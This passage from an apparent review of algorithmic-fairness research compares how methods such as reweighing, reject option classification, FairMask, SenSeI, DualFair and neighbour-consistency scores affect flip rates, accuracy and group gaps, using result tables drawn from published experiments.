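| Adult, race | 9 / 9 | 5 / 4 | 11 / 16 | 11 / 28 |
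| COMPAS, sex | 14 / 28 | 12 / 30 | 9 / 21 | 3 / 36 |
| COMPAS, race | 14 / 24 | 5 / 19 | 13 / 18 | 7 / 34 |
| Bank customers, age | 26 / 31 | 20 / 3 | 22 / 13 | 25 / 69 |
| Heart patients, age | 32 / 7 | 38 / 2 | 28 / 3 | 23 / 97 |
| Credit card holders, sex | 2 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 23 |
| Medical care, race | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 86 |

Reject option classification raised the flip rate in every row. On COMPAS by sex, it cut the gap in approval rates from 14 points to 3, while the flip rate rose from 28% to 36%. On Adult by sex, the gap in approval rates did not change, but the gap in true positive rates fell from 24 points to 11. The method can be set to reduce different group measures, so the gap in approval rates does not show its full effect.

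Some of the reject option figures look wrong. In the medical data, the uncorrected model almost never flipped, so nearly all of the 86% must come from the band, where every change favours the same group. Most of the disadvantaged group would then get the favourable prediction and most of the other group would not, so the gap would be far larger than 4 points. The 97% for heart patients has the same problem, and the 69% for bank customers is doubtful too. For COMPAS by race, the accuracy of 79% is much higher than any other model's on that dataset. The accuracy, precision and recall all match those of Fair-SMOTE on Adult by race, so someone probably copied them from the wrong row. The remaining rows are more believable, and they all show an increase in flips.

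Reweighing lowered the flip rate in seven of the eight rows. On Adult, the largest drop was from 20% to 2%, when sex was the attribute changed, but accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. For credit card holders, the flip rate fell to zero and accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, which is worse than random guessing. Reweighing reduced the gap less often, in five rows, and increased it in two.

Fair-SMOTE lowered the flip rate in six rows and raised it in two. On Adult by race, both measures got worse.

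Across the three methods, the gap shrank in 13 cases. The flip rate fell in eight of these and rose in five, with four of the increases coming from reject option classification. A smaller gap was therefore weak evidence of fewer flips unless one knew which method had produced it.

The small datasets make some of these changes uncertain. The heart dataset has only 297 patients, so each test set has about 59 people. The drop from 7% to 3% under Fair-SMOTE is a change from about four people to two.

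### Why FairMask scores zero

FairMask had a flip rate of zero in every row, which its design guarantees. It trains an ordinary model that takes the sensitive attribute as an input, and a second model that guesses the attribute from a person's other features. To make a decision, it gives the first model this guess instead of the recorded attribute. Changing only the recorded attribute therefore never changes the decision, as with an attribute-blind model.

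FairMask narrowed the gap between men and women on Adult from 18 points to 10, but the gap between racial groups on COMPAS only fell from 14 to 13. Peng and colleagues also shuffled the sensitive attribute at random, and the resulting gaps were within 3 points of FairMask's in every case. FairMask's guesses of the attribute therefore added little to group fairness beyond the effect of disrupting the model's use of the real one.

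The second model's guesses also depend on proxies. On Adult, it treats long working hours as one sign that a person is male. A woman who works long hours may get a man's score, while a woman who works part-time keeps the lower score given to women. FairMask may therefore help women who resemble typical men more than it helps other women.

Other fair models can estimate a person's group without a separate step for it. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) examined neural networks trained for demographic parity, including one that classified whether people in photographs were smiling. The researchers rebuilt the networks so that the estimate of a person's group was a separate output, then replaced it with a typical value for the other group. This changed up to 35% of the predictions. The ordinary flip test would not apply to the smile model, because a photograph has no field for sex that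 a tester could change.

### Conflicting results for reweighing

In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) ran a similar comparison with neural networks. They applied other researchers' methods to ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, three of which changed two attributes at once. Reject option classification raised the flip rate in all ten, which agrees with the FairMask experiments. Reweighing raised the rate in eight, but had lowered it in most of the tests on random forests.

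The example of the experienced applicants suggests a reason. Reweighing removes flips when a model already relies heavily on the sensitive attribute, but can create them when most of the gap between groups comes from proxies. Before any correction, changing sex flipped 20% of the random forest's predictions on Adult and 10.3% of the neural network's. On COMPAS, it flipped 28% of the random forest's predictions and 7.6% of the neural network's, although the neural network had the larger gap between groups. The neural networks had fewer flips to remove, so reweighing was more likely to add some. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also prepared their data differently.

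The difference between learning methods might also explain why reject option classification reduced flips on Adult for Lohia and colleagues but not in the later studies. They reported results for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Unless the model includes terms that combine sex with other features, changing the recorded sex from woman to man shifts everyone's total by the same amount, and a separate threshold for each sex can cancel that shift. In random forests and neural networks, the effect of changing sex can differ from person to person.

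Post-processing did badly overall in Zhang and Sun's experiments. On average, the equalized odds correction raised the flip rate by about 24%, and reject option classification raised it by more than 18%. These are presumably percentage points, since the researchers give their other changes in absolute terms. Reject option classification also lowered accuracy on COMPAS by more than 30%.

Only in-processing methods reduced flips consistently. One, which trains the network with a limit on the chosen group measure, reduced both the gap and the flip rate in eight of the ten cases. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the first network's predictions, and trains the first to make guessing difficult. It reduced flips for every attribute on Adult and German Credit.

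Zhang and Sun were not testing a new fairness method, so they had less reason to favour one than researchers who compare their own method with others. They did propose a way of choosing among existing methods, and it almost always selected in-processing when the aim was to reduce flips. The study's main weakness is that they used the same random seed for each test, so their results do not show how much flip rates vary between training runs.

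### Changing how the model learns

In *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) compared GroupCART, their own method for training fair models, with several others, including exponentiated gradient reduction and MAAT.

Exponentiated gradient reduction trains a series of classifiers and changes the cost of their mistakes as it goes:

1. Train a classifier and measure the gap between groups.
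2. If women's approval rate is too low, make it more costly to refuse women and less costly to refuse men.
3. Train another classifier with the new costs.
4. Repeat until the gap is small enough for the classifiers combined.

The finished model picks one of these classifiers at random for each prediction.

MAAT trains one model to predict accurately and another to be fair between groups, then combines their predictions. If the accurate model uses a person's race, the combined prediction can depend on race too.

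An ordinary decision tree is built by choosing the splits that give the most information about the outcome. GroupCART also penalizes splits that give information about the sensitive attribute. It trains many trees with different penalties, keeps those with the best combinations of accuracy and group fairness, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Splitting directly on sex reveals a person's sex completely, so a large penalty strongly discourages it.

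The researchers again used 20 random splits. The table gives the median gap and flip rate in the same format as before, with an ordinary decision tree as the uncorrected model.

| Dataset and attribute | No correction | Exponentiated gradient | MAAT | GroupCART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 22 / 17 | 11 / 3 | 16 / 7 | 9 / 0 |
| Adult, race | 9 / 6 | 9 / 0 | 6 / 10 | 6 / 0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 11 / 22 | 5 / 11 | 9 / 19 | 8 / 0 |
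| COMPAS, race | 14 / 21 | 5 / 15 | 18 / 20 | 13 / 0 |
| Bank customers, age | 12 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 9 / 4 | 27 / 0 |
| Heart patients, age | 12 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 12 / 4 | not given / 1 |
| Medical care, race | 30 / 7 | 30 / 6 | 24 / 8 | 5 / 0 |

Exponentiated gradient reduction gave the best evidence that a method aimed only at group fairness can also reduce flips. On Adult by sex, it halved the gap and cut the flip rate from 17% to 3% without losing accuracy. The flip rate fell in five of the seven rows and rose by one percentage point in the other two. Accuracy fell by more than 2 points only on Adult by race, from 84% to 81%.

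Some of the model's remaining flips may be due to chance, because it picks a classifier at random for each prediction and Peng and colleagues do not mention using the same draw for both records. The flip rates of 11% and 15% on COMPAS may therefore overstate how much the model depends on sex and race. If the classifiers did not receive the sensitive attribute, every flip would be due to chance.

The results for MAAT were mixed. On Adult by sex, the gap and the flip rate both fell. On Adult by race, the gap shrank from 9 points to 6, but the flip rate rose from 6% to 10%. The flip rate also rose in three other rows, but only by one or two points, which may be an effect of rounding the medians to whole numbers.

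GroupCART's score of zero in six rows is less impressive than it looks because the researchers kept doubling the number of trees, from 5 to 10 to 20, until the flip rate reached zero. They took this as a sign that there were enough trees, but they had in effect chosen a setting that would pass the flip test, an advantage no other method had.

For bank customers, GroupCART removed the flips, but the gap appears to have grown from 12 points to 27. The two models may have been tested on different versions of the dataset, which would make this comparison unfair. The accuracy, precision and recall published for the ordinary tree are possible only if about one customer in eight had the favourable outcome, which is close to the share in the original data. The same calculation for GroupCART gives about one in two.

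A similar difference appears between this study and the FairMask experiments. For bank customers, the uncorrected model had a flip rate of 31% in the earlier study and 2% in the later one. For medical care, the gap was 4 points in the earlier study and 30 in the later one. The published figures imply that the share of bank customers with the favourable outcome was about half in the earlier study and an eighth in the later one, while the share for medical care rose from about 16% to nearly half. Someone probably balanced the earlier bank data and the later medical data by removing records with the more common outcome, which can put many more people close to the threshold. The 31% flip rate therefore depends as much on how the researchers prepared the data as on the bank's customers.

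### Reducing flips does not ensure parity

Two studies from 2026 report both measures, but they first reduced the model's dependence on the sensitive attribute and then checked the gap. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used edited photographs in which only the person's apparent sex had changed. Training a classifier to give both versions the same prediction cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 2.5%, while the equalized odds gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

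Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, looked for decisions that would change if the applicant's sex, race and age group were set to those of the advantaged groups. Correcting these decisions brought the groups' selection rates much closer together but did not make them equal. The system treated education, working hours and type of employer as legitimate qualifications, but they still carried information about the groups.

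## Experiments that trained models to ignore the attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute is the simplest way to pass the flip test, but the model can still use proxies. Several training methods go further by altering each person's record, often including some proxies, and training the model to give both versions the same prediction. Experiments with these methods also measured accuracy and the gaps between groups, so the results help to show whether treating individuals consistently makes groups more equal.

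### Searching for the change that matters most

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced a method called SenSR, and *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) followed with Sensitive Set Invariance, or SenSeI. Both methods require a measure of distance between people that ignores some differences. On the Adult data, changing a person's race or sex adds nothing to this distance, and neither does changing their other features along the combination that best predicts sex. That combination might include marital status and working hours, so the methods also act on some proxies for the sensitive attribute.

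SenSeI repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training records.
2. For each record x, search for an altered record x′ that changes the prediction as much as possible without moving far from x. The search maximises D(R(x), R(x′)) − λ · d(x, x′), where D is the change in the prediction, d is the distance between the records, and λ is the price of distance.
3. Raise λ if the altered records are further away on average than a chosen limit, ε, and lower it if they are closer.
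4. Adjust the model to reduce its errors on the original records plus ρ times the change in prediction between x and x′. A larger ρ puts more weight on consistency.

SenSR also searches for an altered record, but it picks the one with the largest prediction error and trains the model on it, keeping the original outcome. Suppose a man who earns more than $50,000 scores 0.60 and would score 0.45 as a woman. SenSR picks the female version, because its error is larger, and trains the model to predict a high income for that version too. If a high-earning woman scores 0.45 and would score 0.60 as a man, SenSR keeps her sex unchanged, because the male version has the smaller error. SenSeI penalizes the 0.15 difference in both cases.

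Yurochkin and Sun also proved a limit on the share of people whose predictions could change by at least a given amount, τ. Let δ be the largest average change in predictions that alterations can cause if their average distance is at most ε. Then some alteration within distance ε could change the prediction by τ or more for at most a share δ/τ of people. For example, if δ is 0.01, at most 10% of people could see a change of 0.1 or more.

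### What happened on the Adult data

The SenSR study compared its method with four others, and Yurochkin and Sun later added SenSeI to the comparison. The table below omits CoCL, one of the four, because the comparison gives no consistency figures for it. In the "attribute removed" row, the researchers removed race and sex, and also the combination of features that predicts sex.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high earners and low earners. The two consistency columns give the share of people whose prediction stays the same after the change. The last two columns give the larger of the two equalized odds gaps, in percentage points.

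| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency, race and sex | Consistency, marital status | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| Attribute removed | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| SenSeI (ρ = 40) | 76.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 5.3 | 6.4 |

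Adversarial debiasing, which aims at group fairness, halved the gap between men and women but was less consistent than the plain model. The flip rate rose from 13.5% to 15.9% for race and sex, and from 15.2% to 19.3% for marital status. Zhang and Sun, however, found that adversarial debiasing reduced flips for every attribute on the same dataset. The method trains a second network to predict the attribute from the first network's predictions, without information about how the first network produces them. The first network can therefore make sex harder to predict either by ignoring it or by using it to offset the effect of other features, and which happens may depend on the details of training.

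Removing the attribute made every prediction stay the same when race or sex was flipped, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap between men and women fell only from 21.6 to 19.2 points. Passing the flip test therefore did little for group fairness here. SenSR and SenSeI reduced the gap much more, although neither was designed to. They also made predictions depend less on marital status, which is closely tied to sex in this dataset, and this may explain much of the reduction. Balanced accuracy fell by 4 points with SenSR and by 6 with SenSeI.

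The loss of accuracy was smaller in a test on about 400,000 short biographies, where the model predicted each person's occupation. Yurochkin and Sun copied each biography with male and female pronouns swapped. SenSeI raised consistency from 94.2% to 97.7% and cut the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 12.0 to 8.6 percentage points. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 84%. The researchers suggest that ignoring gender helped the model avoid misleading associations between gender and occupation.

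SenSeI was also used to train models to detect toxic comments, with copies of the comments that replaced one identity word with another, such as "gay" with "straight". For 62% of comments, a model trained without SenSeI gave the same answer to all 50 versions, and SenSeI raised this to 77%. It also made accuracy more even across comments about nine groups, but balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%.

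A simpler method swaps identity words at random instead of searching for the most damaging change. It reached 76% on the toxic comments, and its difference from SenSeI is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The search seems to add little if developers already have a good list of words to swap.

### Asking for predictions that are consistent and correct

A model can be consistent and wrong. Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, propose a criterion that rules this out. The strict version requires

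y = f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every other value a′ of the sensitive attribute

Here y is the person's actual outcome, and f is the model's prediction. If a woman repaid her loan, the model must predict repayment for both her and her male copy. A looser version lets the prediction for the copy differ from y in proportion to the copy's distance from the original record, but the prediction for the original must still equal y exactly.

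Li and colleagues argue that this avoids the usual trade-off between individual fairness and accuracy. Other methods push the predictions for similar people together even if one repaid and the other defaulted. Theirs compares a person only with copies of herself in which the sensitive attribute is changed, so it does not pull her prediction towards those of similar people.

Li and colleagues' training method makes a copy of each record for every value of the sensitive attribute and gives all the copies the original person's outcome. It runs the copies through the same network together and penalizes errors on any of them. They call this a Siamese approach, after an existing type of network that processes several inputs in parallel.

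The experiments used the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets, with ten runs each, and the reported results are averages over the three. The "consistent and correct" column gives the share of people for whom the model predicts the right outcome whatever value the sensitive attribute takes.

| Method | Accuracy | Flip consistency | Consistent and correct | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
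| Plain network | 87.1% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.5 |
| Siamese training | 87.4% | 98.6% | 86.7% | 11.1 |
| SenSeI | 85.1% | 99.4% | 84.8% | 5.8 |
| SenSR | 64.8% | 82.2% | 54.9% | 7.7 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, Siamese training made predictions more consistent without reducing accuracy. The paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of 8% to 14% over other fairness methods. Compared with the plain network, accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. SenSR did much worse than in its developers' tests, and its results varied widely, so its settings may not have suited these models.

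Siamese training did not shrink the gap between groups on the real data. Li and colleagues prove that their strict criterion implies demographic parity, but only on data that includes the altered copies. For example, the employer with the attribute-blind model interviews 62.5% of men and 37.5% of women. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and each applicant is also copied with the sex changed, the two groups' records are identical apart from sex and the employer interviews 50% of each. The parity gap on the enlarged data is zero, but the gap among the real applicants is still 25 points. In the experiments, the gap fell from 4.5 points to 0.3 on the enlarged data and rose from 10.5 to 11.1 on the real data.

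Li and colleagues also applied the method to records from Ctrip, a large online travel company, to predict which room service to recommend. They treated six customer habits as sensitive, including how far ahead people book and the usual star level of their hotels. With a three-layer network, flip consistency rose from 52% to 90%, while accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%. The plain network's predictions depended heavily on these habits, but they evidently added little to its accuracy.

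### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Accurate fairness treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that past practices can bias recorded outcomes in favour of privileged applicants, so it matters how the criterion behaves when the outcomes are biased in this way.

Suppose a company has 100 male and 100 female employees whose records are the same except for sex. In each group, 60 are good workers. Managers rate the men correctly but give bad ratings to 20 of the good women, so the data show 60 good men and 40 good women. Two possible models would do as follows:

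| Model | Predictions that match the ratings | Predictions that match actual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that only the men are good | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Predicts that everyone is good | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

The second model ignores sex and is better at identifying good workers, but it looks less accurate because the company measures accuracy against the managers' ratings. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore reappears, but only in the measured accuracy. This fits a remark by Benítez-Peña and colleagues that accurate fairness suggests some trade-offs come from biased data rather than mathematical incompatibility. A company that has only the ratings could not tell that the trade-off was false.

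The strict criterion also cannot hold for everyone in this example. A man with a good rating and a woman with a bad one have the same features, so the criterion would require two different predictions for the same record. This problem arises even without bias whenever people with the same features have different outcomes.

Training on altered copies only partly corrects the managers' bias. Each underrated woman gets a male copy with the same bad rating, so in the enlarged data 50% of both men and women are rated as good workers, when the true figure is 60%. A model that learned these rates would underestimate both groups, because its estimate would rise from 40% to 50% for women and fall from 60% to 50% for men.

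If the bias works through a proxy, the criterion may not detect it. Suppose instead that managers give a bad rating to everyone who has taken a career break, which 40 of the women and 5 of the men have done, and a good rating to everyone else. A model that predicts a bad rating for anyone with a career break matches every rating, and changing the recorded sex never changes its predictions, so it satisfies accurate fairness while reproducing the managers' prejudice.

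SenSeI can correct biased outcomes in some cases. In a simulated example, Yurochkin and Sun represented people as points on a plane and treated those with the same vertical position as similar, but gave them different outcomes depending on their horizontal position. As ρ increased, the network learned to ignore horizontal position. This worked because the distance already treated horizontal position as irrelevant. SenSeI would stop penalizing career breaks only if someone chose a distance that treated them as at least partly irrelevant.

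### Training for both kinds of fairness

If consistency alone leaves a gap between groups, a developer can also train for parity. *DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this by learning a representation, a list of numbers that summarises each person's record and can replace it in any later model.

A generator first creates a counterpart of the opposite sex for each person. It compresses the person's record into a summary from which another network cannot easily predict their sex, then builds a full record from that summary and the opposite sex. Other fields, such as age and relationship, can change too, so the counterpart is closer to those used in counterfactual fairness than to the copy in a flip test.

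DualFair then trains the representation with three aims:

- A person and their counterpart should have similar representations.
- The representations of women and those of men should have the same distribution, so that they do not reveal a person's sex.
- A record and a slightly scrambled version of it should have similar representations, which helps to keep information that is useful for prediction.

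The researchers trained a logistic regression on these representations and compared it with other approaches. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table also shows, in percentage points, the gap in the rate of favourable predictions between women and men, then the average change in predicted probability between a person and their counterpart.

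| Method | Adult: AUC | Adult: gap / change | COMPAS: AUC | COMPAS: gap / change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.906 | 19.3 / 8.1 | 0.735 | 11.8 / 8.7 |
| Same, with counterparts added to the training data | 0.902 | 16.1 / 5.7 | 0.732 | 4.4 / 2.9 |
| L-MIFR (group fairness only) | 0.821 | 3.4 / 14.1 | 0.624 | 1.0 / 10.0 |
| DualFair | 0.800 | 2.9 / 6.4 | 0.724 | 4.0 / 4.1 |

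DualFair improved both kinds of fairness on both datasets, but it greatly reduced accuracy on Adult. On COMPAS, adding the counterparts to the training data worked about as well as DualFair. On Adult, adding them improved consistency but left most of the gap. On a dataset of law students, DualFair brought people's predictions closer to their counterparts', but the gap between women and men grew slightly, from 4.6 to 5.3 points.

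L-MIFR, which limits how much information about sex the representation carries, is one of six methods in the comparison that aim only at group fairness. All six reduced the gap between groups on both Adult and COMPAS. But in eight of the twelve combinations of method and dataset, the average change in prediction between a person and their counterpart was larger than for the plain model.

Han and colleagues also trained versions of DualFair on the Adult dataset with some of its aims removed. Without either fairness aim, the gap was 12 points and the average change was 8. Adding only the group-fairness aim cut the gap to 4 points but left the average change at 8. Adding the individual-fairness aim as well reduced the average change to 6 and the gap to 3.

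These figures may overstate how well DualFair does on the individual measure. The researchers trained it on generated counterparts and presumably tested it with the same generator, while most of the other methods were not trained on such counterparts.

GIFair, by Liu and Wong (2024), also addresses both group and individual unfairness, using adversarial training with a separate penalty for each. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, GIFair takes roughly 30 to 45 minutes to train on the Adult dataset, while DualFair can take several hours.

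### Removing only some of the attribute's effects

The flip test leaves every indirect effect of the attribute in place, while the basic form of counterfactual fairness removes them all. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, take a position in between, which they call selective counterfactual consistency. A written policy sorts the features in a record into three kinds:

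- **Unaffected features**, which the sensitive attribute does not influence.
- **Permitted mediators**, which the attribute influences but which may still affect the decision.
- **Impermissible proxies**, which carry information about the attribute that the decision should not use.

For example, a lender might use the length of a person's credit history, even though older people tend to have longer ones, but rule out phone brand as an impermissible proxy for age.

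Wasif and colleagues designed the method for organisations that train a model together without sharing their raw data. A bank may hold people's account histories while an employer holds their income records, so neither can see every proxy for the sensitive attribute. Each organisation uses a blurred summary of the attribute to identify which of its own features are related to it. A generator then edits the permitted mediators to match a different value of the attribute and leaves the other features alone. Training penalises any resulting change in the prediction, and a separate penalty makes it harder to recover the attribute from the proxies.

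The main penalty does not fit the stated aim very well. It compares two records that differ only in permitted mediators, so it makes the model less sensitive to features the policy allows. It cannot detect reliance on a forbidden proxy, because the proxy has the same value in both records. Wasif and colleagues say they want to prevent abrupt changes in decisions after small, plausible edits, not to remove every effect of the mediators.

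They compared the method with four others on German Credit, heart patients and COMPAS, with age, sex and race as the respective sensitive attributes. The models did not receive these attributes, so every model would pass an ordinary flip test. They instead counted how often the edits changed the predicted class. When the German Credit records were divided evenly, the rate was 0.09% for their method and between 0.68% and 1.56% for the others. When the records were divided unevenly, it was 0.12% for their method and 6% to 8% for the others. Their method's accuracy was about 72% in both cases, at most 1.3 percentage points below the best alternative.

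On the heart data, the new method had the highest accuracy and cut the rate to 2.1%, compared with 9% to 13% for the other methods. But the methods used different generators. If the researchers tested each method on edits from its own generator, milder edits may explain some of the difference, rather than a more stable model.

Wasif and colleagues stress that consistency does not guarantee parity between groups, and that a model can be consistently discriminatory if its policy permits the wrong features. In their experiments, they used a statistical ranking instead of a considered policy. They took the 60% of features most closely related to the attribute as candidate mediators, then classed half of those as proxies. A lender would need to justify each choice, because two lenders with different lists could both report almost no flips and still treat the same applicant differently.

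## Experiments that used other measures of individual treatment

Researchers have also measured individual treatment without changing anyone's record. Some compare each person's prediction with those of similar people, and others check whether an equally good model would make the same prediction. Studies of recommender systems compare how well a system serves different users.

### Agreement with neighbours

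Zemel and colleagues, who introduced neighbour consistency, also proposed LFR, a training method meant to serve both individual and group fairness. LFR describes each person by how close they are to a small set of typical profiles, then predicts the outcome from this description. Training balances three aims: predicting well, preserving the original record, and making the descriptions equally common in both groups. People with similar records are close to the same profiles, so they tend to get similar predictions.

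The developer sets the weight of each aim. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the Adult data with a weight of 15 for parity, 10 for prediction and 0.01 for preserving the record. The weights multiply quantities on different scales, so they are not directly comparable. The method raised the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions from 36% to 93% and lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.7%.

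Neighbour consistency is an average, and Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) argue in *Beyond Consistency* that the average can hide who is treated inconsistently. Suppose two models each make predictions for 100 people, and each person has five neighbours. The first model gives everyone the same prediction as four of their neighbours. The second gives 75 people the same prediction as all five neighbours, and 25 people the same prediction as only one. Both models have a neighbour consistency of 0.8, but the second treats a quarter of the people differently from most of those who resemble them.

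Waller and colleagues therefore proposed two further scores. The first is the share of people who agree with at least a chosen proportion of their neighbours, such as half. It is 100% for the first model and 75% for the second. The second score averages everyone's agreement but counts people below the cut-off as zero. It is 0.80 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) reports these scores for ordinary neural networks. On Adult, neighbour consistency was 0.893, and 8.6% of people received a different prediction from most of their five neighbours. The published scores imply that these people matched only about 1.3 of the five on average, while everyone else matched nearly all of theirs, so the inconsistency was concentrated in a small minority. Some of them may differ from their neighbours in ways that justify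 a different prediction, but none of these scores measures that.

Consistency also depends on the number of neighbours. With 15 neighbours instead of five, the same network's consistency fell from 0.893 to 0.866 on Adult and from 0.880 to 0.830 on COMPAS.

### A score for each person

Zhao and Ng's own measure gives each person a separate score, based on predicted probabilities instead of classes:

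Score of person i = | R(xᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ R(xⱼ) |

R(xᵢ) is the person's predicted probability, and the sum is a weighted average of the predicted probabilities of everyone within a chosen distance. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for people who are more alike. If a woman's predicted chance of repaying is 50% and the weighted average for people like her is 63%, her score is 0.13. A score of 0 would mean that her prediction equals the weighted average.

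In the main experiments, the weights hardly mattered, because a person at the edge of the comparison group counted 97.5% as much as someone with an identical record. The groups were also large. On Adult, the distance limit included 5% to 10% of all pairs of people, so a typical person was compared with several hundred others.

A person's score depends on who else is in the data, so it can change even if their prediction does not. The woman with a 50% chance would have a score of 0 if similar applicants averaged 50% one year, and 0.30 if they averaged 80% the next. Zhao and Ng suggest comparing new applicants with a fixed reference population, but someone still has to choose that population.

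People with nobody close enough to them get a perfect score, because the average then includes only their own prediction. This affected 1.5% of people in the Adult test data but at least a quarter of those in a small dataset of heart attack patients. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many people have a real comparison group. A wider limit leaves fewer people without one but compares everyone with people who are less like them. When Zhao and Ng retrained the model with limits that included 25% of pairs instead of 5%, the average score on Adult rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

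Differences between a person and their neighbours can also cancel in the score. If a person has a prediction of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours have 0 and 1, the score is 0, although each neighbour's prediction differs from the person's by 0.5. Zhao and Ng proved that the score must be small if every pair of people within the chosen distance satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the example shows that a small score does not guarantee that every such pair satisfies it.

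They then trained models to keep the scores low. On Adult, the strongest setting raised neighbour consistency from 0.893 to 0.947, while AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people, fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. On COMPAS, neighbour consistency rose from 0.880 to 0.990, but AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.618, and the average difference between the predictions of comparable defendants shrank from 28 to 9 percentage points. Much of the apparent improvement on COMPAS may therefore come from giving everyone similar predictions.

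The two kinds of per-person score, both meant to identify people who are treated inconsistently, often pick out different people. On Adult, the rank correlation between Zhao and Ng's score and disagreement with neighbours was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. On COMPAS, it was often close to zero. One person in the Adult data got the same predicted class as all five neighbours, yet Zhao and Ng's score was higher for that person than for 99.7% of people. Someone complaining of inconsistent treatment might therefore have evidence under only one of the measures.

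A good result on the flip test doesn't guarantee a good score on this measure either. SenSR, which did well on the flip test in its developers' experiments, gave half of the people in Zhao and Ng's Adult data a prediction more than 0.005 away from their comparison group's average. The figure was 19% for SenSeI and 18% for Zhao and Ng's method. However, 0.005 is only half a percentage point, so many of these differences would be too small to matter.

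Zhao and Ng also report that their training generally raised flip consistency for race and gender on the Adult dataset. This is puzzling because they say their models were attribute-blind, so flip consistency should have been 100% from the start unless the test also changed other fields.

### Different methods change different people's decisions

Unlike Zhao and Ng, Krco and colleagues studied models trained for group fairness. They asked whether methods that reach similar accuracy and parity change decisions about the same people.

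They first trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the Portuguese bank customers, the Taiwanese credit card holders and a Dutch census. They then applied methods from all three stages: LFR, adversarial debiasing, exponentiated gradient reduction, reject option classification and separate thresholds for each group. They adjusted the settings to make the results as similar as possible. For each method, they listed the people whose predicted class differed from the original network's, and calculated how far the lists overlapped:

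Overlap = people on every list / people on at least one list

The overlap was below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% for credit card holders when the aim was demographic parity. Most people whose decision changed under one method would therefore have kept their original decision under at least one other method.

This measure is strict, because a person counts toward the overlap only if every method changes their decision. It also depends on how many decisions each method changes. For credit card holders, reject option classification changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the second method had changed every decision that the first did. On Adult, the numbers of changed decisions would have allowed an overlap of about 45%, so the low overlap there is better evidence that the methods affect different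 people.

The models were also less alike than the researchers intended. On Adult, all the methods with published results brought the ratio of the groups' rates to between 90% and 93%. But exponentiated gradient reduction had an accuracy of 77%, compared with 82% to 83% for the others. On COMPAS, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 70% to 73% for the others.

Two models with equal parity can still give people very different chances of a favourable prediction. In the Adult data, the original network predicted a high income for 28% of men and 9% of women. LFR brought both figures to about 17%. Reject option classification reached parity only by taking favourable predictions away from men, which lowered their figure to 9% and left the women's unchanged. The usual version of the method also gives some favourable predictions to women.

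Some changes worked against parity. On Adult, where the corrections were meant to help women, 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction and 15% of those made by LFR either gave a man a favourable prediction or took one away from a woman. Krco and colleagues suggest that these changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate.

Parity in the whole population also did not extend to every age group. Among people under about 26 in the Adult data, the ratio between women's and men's rates stayed below 50% for most methods.

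### Running the same method again

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times on the same data. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the average percentage of people whose decision differed from the original network's. The second is the percentage whose decision differed in all ten runs. The table leaves out the Dutch census because its figure for reject option classification does not fit the published approval rates.

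| Dataset | LFR | Adversarial debiasing | Exponentiated gradient | Reject option | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.7 / 2.4 | 11.6 / 4.2 | 18.9 / 0.1 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Bank customers | 8.8 / 7.3 | 8.2 / 1.2 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 3.8 / 2.7 |
| COMPAS | 24.5 / 3.3 | 16.5 / 1.5 | 31.1 / 29.7 | 13.6 / 13.6 | 16.0 / 13.5 |
| Credit card holders | 6.7 / 4.2 | 7.4 / 3.1 | 18.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.6 |

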